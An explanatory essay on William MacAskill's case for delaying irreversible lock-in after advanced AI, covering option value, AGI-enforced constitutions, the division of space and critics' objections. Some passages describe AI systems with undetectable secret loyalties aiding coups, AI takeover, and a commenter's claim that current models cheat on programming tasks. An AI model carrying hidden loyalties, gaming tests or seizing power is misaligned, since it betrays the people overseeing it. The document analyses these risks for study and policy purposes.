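# Keeping options open: MacAskill's case for delaying irreversible lock-in

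## The proposal and the ideas behind it

William MacAskill is a Scottish philosopher, a founding figure of the effective altruism movement and a senior research fellow at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to a world with very advanced AI. In *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays, he asks what people alive today could do to improve the very long-run future. Part of his answer is to delay events that could force civilisation onto one trajectory for a very long time, until people better understand which trajectory to choose.

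Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), the fifth essay in the series, lists four ways to keep options open. People could prevent autocracy after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can do. They could delay decisions about who may claim the resources of space, and make new global governance arrangements explicitly temporary. They could also try to slow the intelligence explosion, the very fast progress that may follow once AI systems do the research that improves AI.

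MacAskill offers these ideas as evidence that there is something to do, not as a programme. He writes that he has not vetted them deeply, and he expects that many "will turn out to be misguided or even net-negative upon further investigation". Some may conflict with efforts to prevent human extinction. In many cases, he thinks the next step is more research.

### Survival and quality

Longtermists, who treat improving the distant future as a key moral priority, have mostly worried about extinction. MacAskill distinguishes between Surviving and Flourishing. Surviving is the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century, whether from extinction or from permanent disempowerment by AI. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids that loss. He measures that value against the best feasible future, which he sets at the 99.99th percentile of how well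 things could go.

Multiplying Surviving by Flourishing gives the expected value of the future. If Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is 10%, the future is worth 8% of the best feasible one. Eliminating all risk of catastrophe would raise that to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Eliminating every shortfall in quality instead would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating all risk of catastrophe.

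These inputs are illustrative, though MacAskill says they are close to his own views. Other inputs change the ratio greatly. It is 361 to 1 if Surviving is 95% and Flourishing is 5%, and 9,801 to 1 if they are 99% and 1%. In general, the ratio is S(1 − F) / F(1 − S), where S is Surviving and F is Flourishing. It equals 1 when S and F are equal and falls below 1 when F is higher. With Surviving at 80% and Flourishing at 90%, raising Surviving to 100% would add 18 points, while raising Flourishing to 100% would add only 8.

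So the case depends on Flourishing being low. MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse defend that estimate in two of the essays, arguing that a near-best future is a narrow target and that future people are unlikely to home in on it. One of their models calculates the value of the future by multiplying together society's scores on several independent challenges, such as the treatment of digital minds or the division of space. If society scores 80% on each of ten challenges, the future is worth only about 11% of the best. Someone who thinks that a free and prosperous society would already be nearly as good as anything possible will reject the model, and on that view most of the 72 points disappear.

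The calculation also measures only the size of the problem, not how much anyone can do about it. MacAskill regards doubt about tractability as the strongest argument against his perspective, and he claims only that work on quality is roughly as high a priority as work on survival. Delay appeals to him because it requires little knowledge. He thinks people today have almost no idea what the best feasible futures would look like, and that committing to one vision now would be a great mistake.

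### What lock-in means

Improving the quality of the future matters on this scale only if the improvement lasts. A common objection is that the effects of present actions will wash out over long enough periods, with extinction as the exception. MacAskill responds to this objection in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). To answer it, he has to say what it means for an effect to last, and he finds the usual term, "lock-in", surprisingly hard to define.

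Defining lock-in as a state that society cannot leave, as the word literally suggests, would exclude some of the central cases it ought to cover. MacAskill's counterexample is a group of rulers who shape society as they like and keep it that way indefinitely. They could change their minds and alter the society, but they won't.

If a locked-in state is instead defined as any state that persists with high probability, what counts depends on how finely one describes the state. A pleasant and prosperous society that lasted for thousands of years would count if described loosely, although few people would call it locked in. Under a strict description, a society stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust would not count, because its condition keeps changing. The definition also misses turning points. MacAskill imagines either the United States or China becoming the dominant world power after the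 creation of superintelligence, AI far beyond the best humans in every domain. Even if the winner's system of government changed dramatically over the following centuries, which country won could make a lasting difference to how good the future can be expected to be.

MacAskill's preferred definition of lock-in comes from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Before a lock-in event, observers face "notable uncertainty" about how some feature of the world will eventually turn out. Afterwards they face significantly less, and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability. Lock-in doesn't require change to stop, so the contest between the US and China qualifies even if both systems of government would have kept changing. *AGI and Lock-in* focuses especially on global value lock-in, after which all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set and are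 very unlikely ever to adopt values from outside it.

There is no sharp line for how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a reduction is significant. MacAskill concludes that lock-in, on this definition, is basically a large amount of predictable path-dependence, meaning that the outcome depends on earlier events that could easily have gone otherwise. He adds that the word "lock-in" caused a lot of confusion while he was drafting, and that it may lead people to underestimate their influence.

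He therefore prefers "persistent path-dependence", which requires that an effect could easily have failed to occur if history had gone differently, that its expected duration is a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that it predictably changes the expected value of the future. The third condition matters for any policy of delay. If an event settled for ever which of two equally good calendars the world uses, it would sharply reduce uncertainty about calendars, but nobody would have a reason to postpone it.

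### Keeping options open and steering

Someone who expects such an event can try to delay it or to improve the path that results. Forethought calls the first approach "keeping our options open" and the second "steering our trajectory". Steering includes designing good governance for whatever project builds superintelligence, giving AI systems decent values, working out what rights AIs should have, improving voting and other collective decisions, and preventing catastrophes that wouldn't cause extinction but could destroy democracies.

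Space appears under both tasks. Governments could keep options open by restricting the taking of resources beyond Earth for a time, and they could steer by working out a fair way to divide those resources before anyone takes them. When MacAskill introduces the second task, he concedes that he thinks the world will probably not choose to delay. He therefore expects his proposal to fail on one of his four measures, and is already planning for that.

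Unlike steering, delaying does not require a view about which paths are better. But people who delay have to believe that later decision-makers will choose better than present ones would, and will still be free to choose.

### From molten glass to viatopia

MacAskill had been working towards the idea for years. His book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) compares history to molten glass. Society is still malleable and can take many shapes, but it may later set, in a beautiful shape or a deformed one, or shatter. Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, identifies the contentious claims behind the image: that society is relatively plastic now, that people can shape its future values, and that in history early plasticity gives way to later rigidity. The 2025 proposal also assumes that people can keep society malleable for longer.

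MacAskill's early proposal for using the time was the long reflection, a stable and safe period in which humanity works out what is valuable before it acts irreversibly on a large scale. In a 2018 interview, quoted at length in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), he describes a world that has cut extinction risk to almost nothing and has far greater technological power than ours, but holds off from settling the stars. Perhaps 10 billion people spend 10,000 years debating what is of value, a small delay for a civilisation that might last billions of years. In the meantime, they commit only to things that look good on almost any moral view, such as better empirical understanding, more empathy and more cooperation. In another interview that year, he said that telling a very capable AI to work out what is right and then do it would be "quite a reckless thing to do", because it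 would close off the options that the long reflection is meant to protect.

The EA Forum's *Long reflection* records proposed lengths for the reflection ranging from centuries to millions of years. It also gives the main criticism, which is that reaching near-zero risk would almost certainly require large, irreversible decisions about space, global governance and the enhancement of human minds, the same decisions the reflection was supposed to inform. Humanity may therefore not be able to secure its safety first and reflect afterwards.

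MacAskill's 2022 book describes a "lock-in paradox", in which society must lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. The economist Robin Hanson thought MacAskill had not taken this problem seriously enough. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that any central power strong enough to promote a long reflection, or to limit competition between nations, could itself freeze values in place. He also doubts that expert deliberation has done much to change values in the past. The first objection is more damaging because a period of openness needs somebody to enforce it, and the enforcer may not step down.

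Viatopia is a newer and less demanding concept. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines it as a halfway stage from which society is on course for a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. Similarly, a teenager with no idea what to do in life can still see that a good education will help. MacAskill contrasts viatopia with utopianism, which means choosing an ideal society and aiming for it, and with solving the most urgent problems one at a time. He thinks this piecemeal approach gives no guidance on questions such as whether to speed AI up or slow it down. The long reflection is one possible form of viatopia. In a footnote to the newsletter version, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill suggests that the reflection might take little calendar time because superintelligence could do so much thinking.

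Preserving optionality is now one of ten items on a provisional list. The others include material abundance, very low catastrophic risk, the ability to avoid war, and debate in which better arguments win out over time. The footnotes define a viatopia more exactly as a society whose expected value is at least 50% of that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. By this definition, a society with only one course left would qualify if that course was worth 60% of the best feasible outcome. Open options are therefore a means here, and a society could in principle have too many of them. The list also includes enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the arrangement, which brings back a milder form of the lock-in paradox.

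### Preventing autocracy after AGI

The measure against autocracy, one of the four, protects the people who would choose later. Forethought gives several reasons not to count on a dictator to keep the future open, though one could in principle do so by giving up power or by reflecting at length on how to use it. Dictators tend to want to entrench themselves. Moral progress often depends on open debate, and a dictator need never hear an opposing view. The people most likely to win such power are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. And one ruler's preferences would replace the compromises that people with different moral views might otherwise reach.

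Democracies could fall suddenly. Here Forethought draws on *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, which names three dangers:

- Developers could make AI systems loyal to an individual leader instead of to institutions.
- AI systems could carry secret loyalties that nobody can detect.
- A small group could gain exclusive access to AI capabilities that make a coup possible, in strategy, cyber-warfare or weapons development.

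In response, MacAskill suggests rules that require AI to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, backed by robust testing and by information security that limits even senior executives' access. Governments could buy military AI from several providers, involve several branches of the state in oversight, and require enough transparency for outsiders to spot trouble. Secret loyalties look hardest to deal with. If testing the finished system cannot detect them, protection has to come from controls on who can tamper with the system during development.

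A rule that AI must refuse to help with coups also raises the question of how obedient AI should be. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill lists attempts to seize power among the rare situations in which an AI's character matters most. At one extreme he places a wholly obedient AI, a tool like a hammer, which would help with a coup if its owner told it to. Yet he also sees a strong argument that AI without any vision of the good is safer in another respect, because it has no goals of its own for which to seize power. He says that only evidence can settle the question. Refusing to help with a coup requires much less than a general drive to do good, so this safeguard may add little to the risk that an AI seizes power for itself.

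Democracies could also decay slowly. Citizens have long had bargaining power because states needed their labour and military service, and AGI could end both needs. MacAskill suggests spreading superintelligent advisers widely, so that people get the best possible advice on keeping power distributed. But advice does little to replace lost bargaining power, because a citizen who understands exactly how a government is eroding her rights may still have nothing it needs that she could withhold.

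For countries that are already autocratic, MacAskill proposes tools for communicating, planning and sharing knowledge that would be hard to censor even with advanced AI surveillance. To stop those countries from dominating the world after AGI, democracies could remove unnecessary regulatory barriers to their own AI development while keeping safety measures. They could slow their rivals with targeted export controls and security against the theft of AI models, and the US could decline to build massive data centres in autocratic countries. He does not want a single democracy to dominate either, since it might well turn autocratic once it no longer needs human workers or soldiers. He suggests a multilateral AGI project, or a larger role for other democracies in making advanced chips.

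Faster AI development in democracies is in tension with a slower intelligence explosion, and MacAskill accepts that many of the actions he suggests could feed an international arms race. He also suggests treaties, including between the US and China, and credible American commitments to share the benefits of AGI and respect other countries' sovereignty, so that rivals feel less need to race. These steps carry less risk of escalation, but they require rivals to trust a country that may soon be strong enough to break its promises.

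## Why advanced AI could make some choices permanent

The case for delay assumes that some choices made this century could last. One objection is that their effects will fade, because civilisation has changed constantly and very little that people did in the distant past has had lasting effects they could have foreseen. Extinction would be an exception, so the objection implies that longtermists should concentrate on survival.

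MacAskill begins his Forethought essay on path-dependence by questioning that exception. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not build a civilisation while the Earth remained habitable. Even if none did, he sees about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the cosmos. If both chances are 50%, the region has a 25% chance of staying empty. Someone who expects the replacement civilisations to be as good as ours should then value preventing extinction about 75% less.

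The sceptic would find it even harder to treat AI takeover as a special case, because the AIs would probably build a civilisation of their own. Anyone who thinks this would be bad in the long run is already judging one lasting civilisation to be worse than another. MacAskill sees no strong reason to allow that judgement but rule out a similar one about American or Chinese dominance.

He then argues that past change is a poor guide to the future, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in a slot. Societies have kept changing because rulers die, the next generation holds different values, subjects rebel, inventions shift the balance of power and outsiders invade. Advanced AI could help end each of these sources of change. Invention would stop causing upheaval at "technological maturity", the hypothetical point at which society has discovered almost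 everything it could. Better forecasting would also save rulers from many of the mistakes and natural disasters that used to bring them down.

### A constitution enforced by AGI

*AGI and Lock-in*, the paper by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, contains the most detailed account of how an institution could last. MacAskill summarises it by imagining a hegemon, such as a country, an alliance or a world government, that has unrivalled military power and wants to keep a constitution in force indefinitely. It would take four steps:

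1. The hegemon aligns an AGI with the constitution, so that the AGI understands the text and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives the AGI the power to enforce the text. The AGI could run the country outright. Alternatively, the hegemon could design all military and police AIs to obey the constitution, stop anyone from building disloyal AIs, and consult the AGI in disputes.
3. It stores copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, in several places, so that no single accident or attack can destroy them all.
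4. It reloads the original AGI to check that later versions, which change as they learn, still have the original goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

The first step requires solving the alignment problem, which is how to give AI the goals its makers intend. Nobody has solved it yet. Finnveden and his co-authors think it could be solved with enough time and effort. They add that if people keep building more capable AI without a solution, the likely result is permanent rule by misaligned AI. Failure at this step would therefore not restore the usual pattern of change in human history.

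The fourth step is complicated because an AGI restored after 300 years would know nothing of the dispute it had to settle, and whoever briefed it could sway its ruling. The paper proposes briefing several copies in different ways and having them debate the answer. Majority votes among many slightly different AIs could also cancel out random changes in values, but they wouldn't protect against a flaw that all the copies share. One reader of the paper imagined a civilisation whose AIs accept a persuasive but mistaken argument about what their own goal requires, and end up pursuing something else. An institution could guard against this by forbidding any reasoning that might change its values, but that would end progress in philosophy.

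Finnveden and his co-authors conclude that, more likely than not, an institution could remove almost any internal source of drift it wanted to. If no rival could challenge it, the institution could last for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. Alien civilisations, the exhaustion of usable resources or a universe-wide physical catastrophe could still end it.

Even without a single hegemon, one country could set up such a constitution at home, and the constitution would last if that country kept a stable share of world power. Two countries could also bind themselves to a treaty forever if each could verify that the other's military and police AIs would obey it. To verify that, they would need a way to read an AI's goals from its weights.

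### Death, birth and changes of mind

Even without such a constitution, the same people could stay in charge. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training a close imitation of it, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Medicine that stopped ageing could keep biological rulers in power too.

Rulers who die could still choose their successors' values. Most future minds will probably be AIs, whose makers can choose what the AIs want, and parents may eventually be able to do the same for their children. A dictator could then create a population that sincerely supports the regime, which would make surveillance unnecessary. Even without a dictator, a well-meaning society could stop moral progress by designing its children to share its moral views, if that progress depends on new generations seeing things afresh.

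Finally, people may become able to rewrite their own beliefs and preferences. A religious zealot could choose a faith that no evidence could weaken. Others might give in to social pressure to make their loyalties permanent. Some preferences would also be self-sustaining. For example, someone who chooses to obey a teacher, and to keep wanting to obey, has no motive to undo the change. Such changes matter for the long term mainly if the people who make them hold power for a very long time.

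### The first division of space

Defence-dominance means that holding territory or resources is much easier than taking them. On Earth it has never lasted. Castles and trenches favoured defenders only until attackers found ways to overcome them. If star systems were very easy to defend at technological maturity, attackers would find no new way to overcome those defences, and the first division of space could last indefinitely. Owners might trade or give away some of their stars, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first one.

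Forethought considers three ways to make that division. Under "finders keepers", whoever had the most power when settlement began would keep it. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. A principled rule might avoid both results, but any mistake in the rule could last just as long.

The first division could come soon after an intelligence explosion. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond. Each spacecraft could carry an AGI and tiny robots able to build an industrial base on arrival.

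Even if borders were permanent, the values inside them could change. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes colonies that slowly diverge through cultural evolution. Some could waste resources in a race to expand, or create suffering on an astronomical scale that their neighbours would be powerless to stop. If physics allows a process that destroys everything it reaches, some colonies might trigger it, and it could destroy even a colony that nobody could conquer.

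The essay's solution is to put a superintelligent guard on every probe to enforce a narrow universal code and ensure that any further probes carry a copy of the guard. The essay describes this as a lock-in event, and would probably oppose it without strong guarantees that the guard would enforce nothing else. Defence-dominance alone therefore makes ownership more predictable than what each colony will eventually be like.

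### Lock-in escape velocity

A group that wants permanent power does not need all of this technology at the start. If the leaders of a world government can make it very likely that they will stay in power for 10 years, they could use those years to secure another 20, and then use the 20 to secure another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could come well before anyone has the means to hold power indefinitely, and he thinks a group could already reach it.

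For leaders to hold power indefinitely, each term must be safer than the last as well as longer. Ten terms that start at 10 years and double each time add up to 10,230 years. If the leaders had a 90% chance of keeping power through each term, they would have only a 35% chance of keeping it through all ten, and that chance would keep falling towards zero with further terms. But if the risk of losing power began at 10% and halved with every term, they would have about an 81% chance of never losing it. MacAskill gives reasons to expect the risk to fall, such as better forecasting and the power to prevent rebellion, but he does not estimate how fast.

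MacAskill's historical example is the Founding Fathers of the United States, who wrote liberal values into the Constitution. Those values have survived in recognisable form for about 250 years and gained influence. MacAskill says it seems possible that the US will reach superintelligence first and that AGI will then enforce institutions that embody those values. In that case, the Founders will have steered the long-run future in a direction they would have preferred.

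### From feasible to likely

*AGI and Lock-in* is mainly about what would be technically feasible. It acknowledges that almost nobody may want to create an institution that its founders could not later change. It also acknowledges that most people might reach similar views on what is good after enough thought, in which case early events would matter much less.

Forethought argues that lasting effects are fairly likely. During an intelligence explosion, capabilities would grow so fast that one country or coalition could turn a small lead into a decisive one. Its leaders would have good short-term reasons to build surveillance and other controls, such as guarding against easily made bioweapons, and those controls would also protect their own position. Longer lives would give them a selfish reason to hold on to power, even if they didn't care what happened after they died.

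MacAskill also notes that rulers have often tried to entrench their beliefs. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. But his examples are better evidence that rulers want to entrench their beliefs than that they succeed, because two of the other regimes he cites, Nazi Germany and the Khmer Rouge, fell to foreign armies within about a decade of the purges he describes. The likelihood of lock-in therefore depends heavily on whether future rulers would still face outside rivals.

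His overall estimate is that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, and that most of the fall will come from causes other than extinction or disempowerment by AI. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes spread around their average. If V is the value of the future and X is everything that happens by 2100, then

Var(V) = E[Var(V | X)] + Var(E[V | X]).

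The first term on the right is the uncertainty we would expect to remain after learning the events of this century. The second is the uncertainty those events resolve, which MacAskill puts at about a third of the total.

This figure is his own judgement, not the output of a model. It also leaves most of the uncertainty in place, since the standard deviation, a more familiar measure of spread, would fall by only about 18%. Some of that fall could come from discovery instead of lock-in. For example, if scientists learned that aliens had already settled most nearby galaxies, estimates of the future would narrow even though nobody had made an irreversible choice.

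### How soon AGI could arrive

In August 2025, MacAskill cited the forecasting site Metaculus, which put the chance of AGI, on one definition, at 77% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. In *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, his short summary of the essay for Forethought, he estimated a more than one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion would start within ten years.

Some forecasters now expect it much sooner. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecasts when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect this in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) puts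 the chance of such AI researchers in 2027 at somewhat under half.

Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that LEAP, a panel of experts and experienced forecasters, gave a median date of 2050 for AGI in a survey published in June. The panel defined AGI as AI that outperforms top-decile experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. But Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that experts had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress, and that superforecasters, who have outstanding prediction records, had underestimated it more. The LEAP survey also closed in May, before the evidence that most changed the AI Futures Project's forecast.

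That evidence came from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, which spent 11 weeks studying the AI company Anthropic. Lorica (2026) summarises the findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent messier work. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

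Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of this happening by November at under 4%, even in their most aggressive forecast. An error that large is a reason to take early dates seriously, but also to avoid relying too heavily on the revised ones. The mechanisms MacAskill describes could be available this century whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2050, though the earlier date would leave far less time to prepare for them. METR's findings are evidence about the pace of AI research, not direct evidence about whether anyone would use AGI to lock in society's course.

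### Would it last?

Schliesser doubts that early plasticity gives way to later rigidity. He finds no measure of plasticity in *What We Owe the Future*, and notes that it describes the present as both full of competing worldviews and culturally homogeneous. The book compares our age to China's Hundred Schools of Thought, a time of great philosophical variety. Schliesser points out that historians also call it the Warring States period, and that the absence of an empire helped variety to flourish. In his view, MacAskill attributes to technology effects that institutions cause, since writing is a technology too and it greatly increased the number of ideas in circulation.

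The 2025 essay partly answers this criticism by treating the global concentration of power as a separate cause of lock-in, but it gives no measure of how malleable society is now.

Schliesser also argues that lock-in through AGI would require something close to world peace, because *AGI and Lock-in* describes most of the world's economic and military powers agreeing to set up the lasting institution. But the paper presents that agreement as one way lock-in could become feasible, not as a requirement. MacAskill's later essay describes other routes, including a decisive national lead and a stable balance between powers that cannot conquer one another.

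A reader of the Forethought summary asked what would happen if several immortal rulers or AI institutions held conflicting values and kept fighting. Natural selection might then continue among them, leaving the outcome as unsettled as the course of evolution. MacAskill's argument depends on either a single winner or a lasting stalemate, since otherwise an institution could preserve its values perfectly and still lose a war.

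The forum post *on owning galaxies* questions whether today's property rights would survive superintelligence. It criticises people who expect their shares in AI companies to buy them galaxies. Property rights depend on someone's power to enforce them, and the post argues that a superintelligence would have no more reason to respect human property claims than the Spanish had to leave the Aztecs their gold. Even an AI that cared about humanity would have no obvious reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it was built. Another post, *dos capital*, asks why anyone should expect private property to be secure in the long run, even on Earth.

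The blogger Scott Alexander, whom *on owning galaxies* tentatively lists among the people it criticises, replied in the comments. He agreed that humans would get nothing from a misaligned AI, but defended the survival of property as one scenario among many. He argued that developers might succeed in making AI follow a company's published rules as intended, and that shareholders, safety staff and the government would resist rewriting those rules for one person's benefit. The transition might also be too quick for anyone to replace the existing order. Others answered that current models cheat on programming tasks, which suggests that they have not absorbed their rules, and that a chief executive might design the board meant to act as a check.

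If the sceptics are right, claims to star systems could be worthless, whether people bought them at auction or received them under a fair division agreed in advance. The stars would instead go first to whoever could take and hold them, whether a small group of people or the AIs themselves. Defence-dominance could make that allocation just as permanent.

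## The argument that waiting is worth its cost

Even if some choices made this century prove permanent, people might do best to make them straight away. The case for waiting needs five premises:

1. The choice is hard to undo.
2. Present judgement about it is poor.
3. Later judgement will be better, and the people in charge will act on it.
4. The choice will still be open when that better judgement arrives.
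5. Waiting costs less than it gains.

Together they amount to a claim about option value, the extra expected value of keeping a choice open so that it can be made with better information. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out the logic in 1974 in papers on irreversible decisions, such as whether to develop wild land. The owner can build next year instead of now, but can't restore the wilderness after building. If the owner will learn during that year what the wilderness is worth, a calculation that treats the decision as now or never undervalues leaving the land alone. It omits quasi-option value, which is the gain from being able to learn before deciding, provided one puts off the irreversible step.

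Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck gave a business example in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. A firm can spend $1,600 on a factory that makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $200 now, and next year the price will move permanently to either $300 or $100, with equal probability. At 10% interest, building now is worth $600 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $773 on average, even though the firm gives up the first year's sale.

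If the firm could sell the factory back at full price, it would have no reason to wait. The same is true of most political decisions because they can be reversed, which is why the first premise matters. Quasi-option value measures how much learning adds to the value of waiting. Even when it is positive and the choice is irreversible, waiting can be worse than acting now if the delay is expensive or dangerous.

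### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers that are not MacAskill's. Suppose two rules for dividing up space are equally likely to be the right one. The right rule is worth 100 and the wrong one 20, so choosing now yields 60 on average. If people who wait pick the right rule 80% of the time, waiting yields an average of 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 84.

Now suppose that the delay costs c, and that with probability r somebody else seizes the resources first, an outcome worth only 10. Waiting then yields

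(1 − r) × 84 + r × 10 − c = 84 − 74r − c.

Waiting beats choosing now if r is below (24 − c)/74, where c is the value lost by delaying. This limit is about 32% if the delay loses nothing and about 26% if it loses 5.

The quasi-option value in this example is 24(1 − r), the difference between the value of waiting with the chance to learn and the value of waiting without it. If r is 40% and the delay itself causes no loss, learning adds 14.4 to the value of waiting, but waiting is still 5.6 worse than choosing now.

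The result also depends on how good later judgement turns out to be. With a free delay:

| Chance that later deciders pick the right rule | Value of waiting if nobody seizes the resources | Highest risk of seizure at which waiting still pays |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 0% |
| 60% | 68 | 14% |
| 80% | 84 | 32% |
| 90% | 92 | 39% |
| 100% | 100 | 44% |

Waiting gains nothing at 50% reliability, and below that it does harm even if the delay itself loses nothing and carries no risk. If the risk of seizure is above 44%, waiting is not justified even if the later decision is certain to be perfect.

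### How poor is present judgement?

As evidence that people aren't ready to choose, MacAskill mostly lists questions he can't answer. In Forethought's essay on practical measures, he asks whether everyone should get an equal share of space, and whether "everyone" includes past generations, future generations and digital people. He also asks whether owners may create beings that suffer terribly, and how many star systems to leave as nature reserves.

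MacAskill is just as unsure about the rights of AI systems. If humans own all digital minds, most of the beings who ever live could be property. If digital minds can vote, they could soon outnumber human voters and determine the course of society.

But people are more ignorant about some things than others, and some protections may be worth locking in now, before worse values win. MacAskill himself supplies much of the case for this. He thinks the world is more democratic today than we should expect if history were rerun, which suggests that an open future could well be less democratic. In the essay on path-dependence, Forethought acknowledges that failing to lock in one's values "might seem morally reckless", because a fascist regime might take over later.

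The essay adds that a fascist could use the same reasoning against liberal democracy. If everyone acted on it, they would race to lock in their values first, and the strongest would win. That is a good reason to agree on restraint, but it won't persuade someone who thinks the fascists will race anyway.

A better reply is to judge each choice separately. In the worked example, if people today could pick the right rule 90% of the time, choosing now would yield 92, and leaving the decision to people who are right 80% of the time would lose 8. Choosing now may be better for a ban on torturing digital minds, but not for a formula for dividing galaxies.

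Even modest protections are risky, since MacAskill thinks a few minimal moral norms could lead to a much more thorough lock-in over time. He also argues, when discussing what values to give AI, that a slightly wrong moral view is more likely to persist than a slightly wrong way of forming moral views, which may correct itself. By that reasoning, the safest things to protect now are those that help people find their mistakes, such as open debate and elections. Protecting them also keeps other choices open, so this part of the objection mostly supports his proposal.

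The forum post *Thoughts on William MacAskill’s Better Futures* raises the opposite worry, that a space treaty passed now could be a mistake if superintelligence would later have made a better one possible. Restrictions meant to delay lock-in also rely on present judgement, and they can do lasting damage if nobody can remove them.

### Would later judgement be better?

MacAskill expects much of the improvement to come from AI. He suggests using it to forecast, check facts, advise politicians and help people reflect on their values, and he wants donors to pay for AI to research large strategic questions as soon as it is good enough. He also recognizes that AI could produce sophisticated arguments for false claims faster than people can assess them, or give great power to whoever first learns to use it for persuasion. He guesses that society is more likely to rely on AI advice too little than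 too much.

Some critics of the long reflection think that waiting could make people worse at thinking. In trade, engineering and even war, people who misunderstand the world suffer for it. If society halted physical progress to concentrate on moral philosophy, it would lose much of this feedback, and ideas could spread because they were enjoyable or fashionable, or because doubters were afraid to speak. Without growth, one group could gain only at another's expense, and people would use moral arguments to fight for a larger share. These critics would prefer reflection to happen alongside growth and space settlement.

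This is a serious objection to a society that stops growing, but humanity could keep growing while it delays claiming the stars, at least at first. According to Toby Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), a study of the physical limits on spacefaring civilisations, humanity controls about one ten-thousandth of the power the planet could provide. If energy use grew by 3% a year, it would take about 310 years to reach that limit. If it doubled every six months, as it might during an industrial explosion, it would take less than seven. So a restriction lasting decades could be harmless if the economy grows slowly, but stifling if it grows very fast. The critics' case is much stronger against 10,000 years of reflection than against the limited delays MacAskill now proposes.

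The case for waiting is also in some tension with MacAskill's own pessimism. He and Moorhouse doubt that future people will reach a near-best future, which raises the question of why the decision should be left to them. One answer is that future people only have to do better than we would. MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that the most is at stake in scenarios where people have a good chance of converging on accurate moral views. If reflection leads nowhere, the future will probably be far from the best whatever anyone does now, so a premature choice loses less. This is a reason to plan for the cases in which reflection works, but it doesn't make those cases more likely, and waiting has downsides whether or not reflection works.

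### Who would decide?

Better judgement won't help if the people in charge don't care about it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz raise this problem for a related argument about extinction in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. Someone who is unsure whether humanity's future will be good might still want humanity to survive, because later generations could decide not to settle space, whereas extinction would leave no choice.

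Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this argument is weak. They expect most future harm to come from worlds controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who would make worse decisions than people would today. Agents wise and unselfish enough to refrain from settling space would probably have settled it fairly well anyway, so the option to refrain is available mostly in futures where it would prevent the least harm.

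*The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* extends the point to s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. People in a dystopia are unlikely to have the power or the motivation to stop and reflect, and if they had both, it probably wouldn't be a dystopia. The post quotes the researcher Lukas Gloor, who expects most future suffering to come from things going wrong unexpectedly and passing a point of no return, rather than from decisions made after years of careful thought.

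MacAskill's proposal has the same weakness whenever delay hands the decision to worse people. Suppose, in the worked example, that careful deciders pick the right rule 90% of the time and indifferent ones never do. Waiting then beats choosing now only if careful deciders will be in charge in more than about 56% of futures, even if the delay itself does no harm and carries no risk of seizure. His case therefore depends heavily on preventing autocracy.

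But the argument about extinction doesn't carry over completely. The option to end civilisation is valuable only if the future is terrible, but even a decent society would benefit from being able to choose a better rule for space, because well-meaning people could easily divide the stars badly if they were rushed. One commenter on the post asked for a narrower title, because the existing one suggested that preserving options doesn't work in general. Another argued that preventing bad lock-ins looks good whether one expects the future to be good or bad. The post's author replied that a mediocre lock-in might still be preferable if it prevented something worse.

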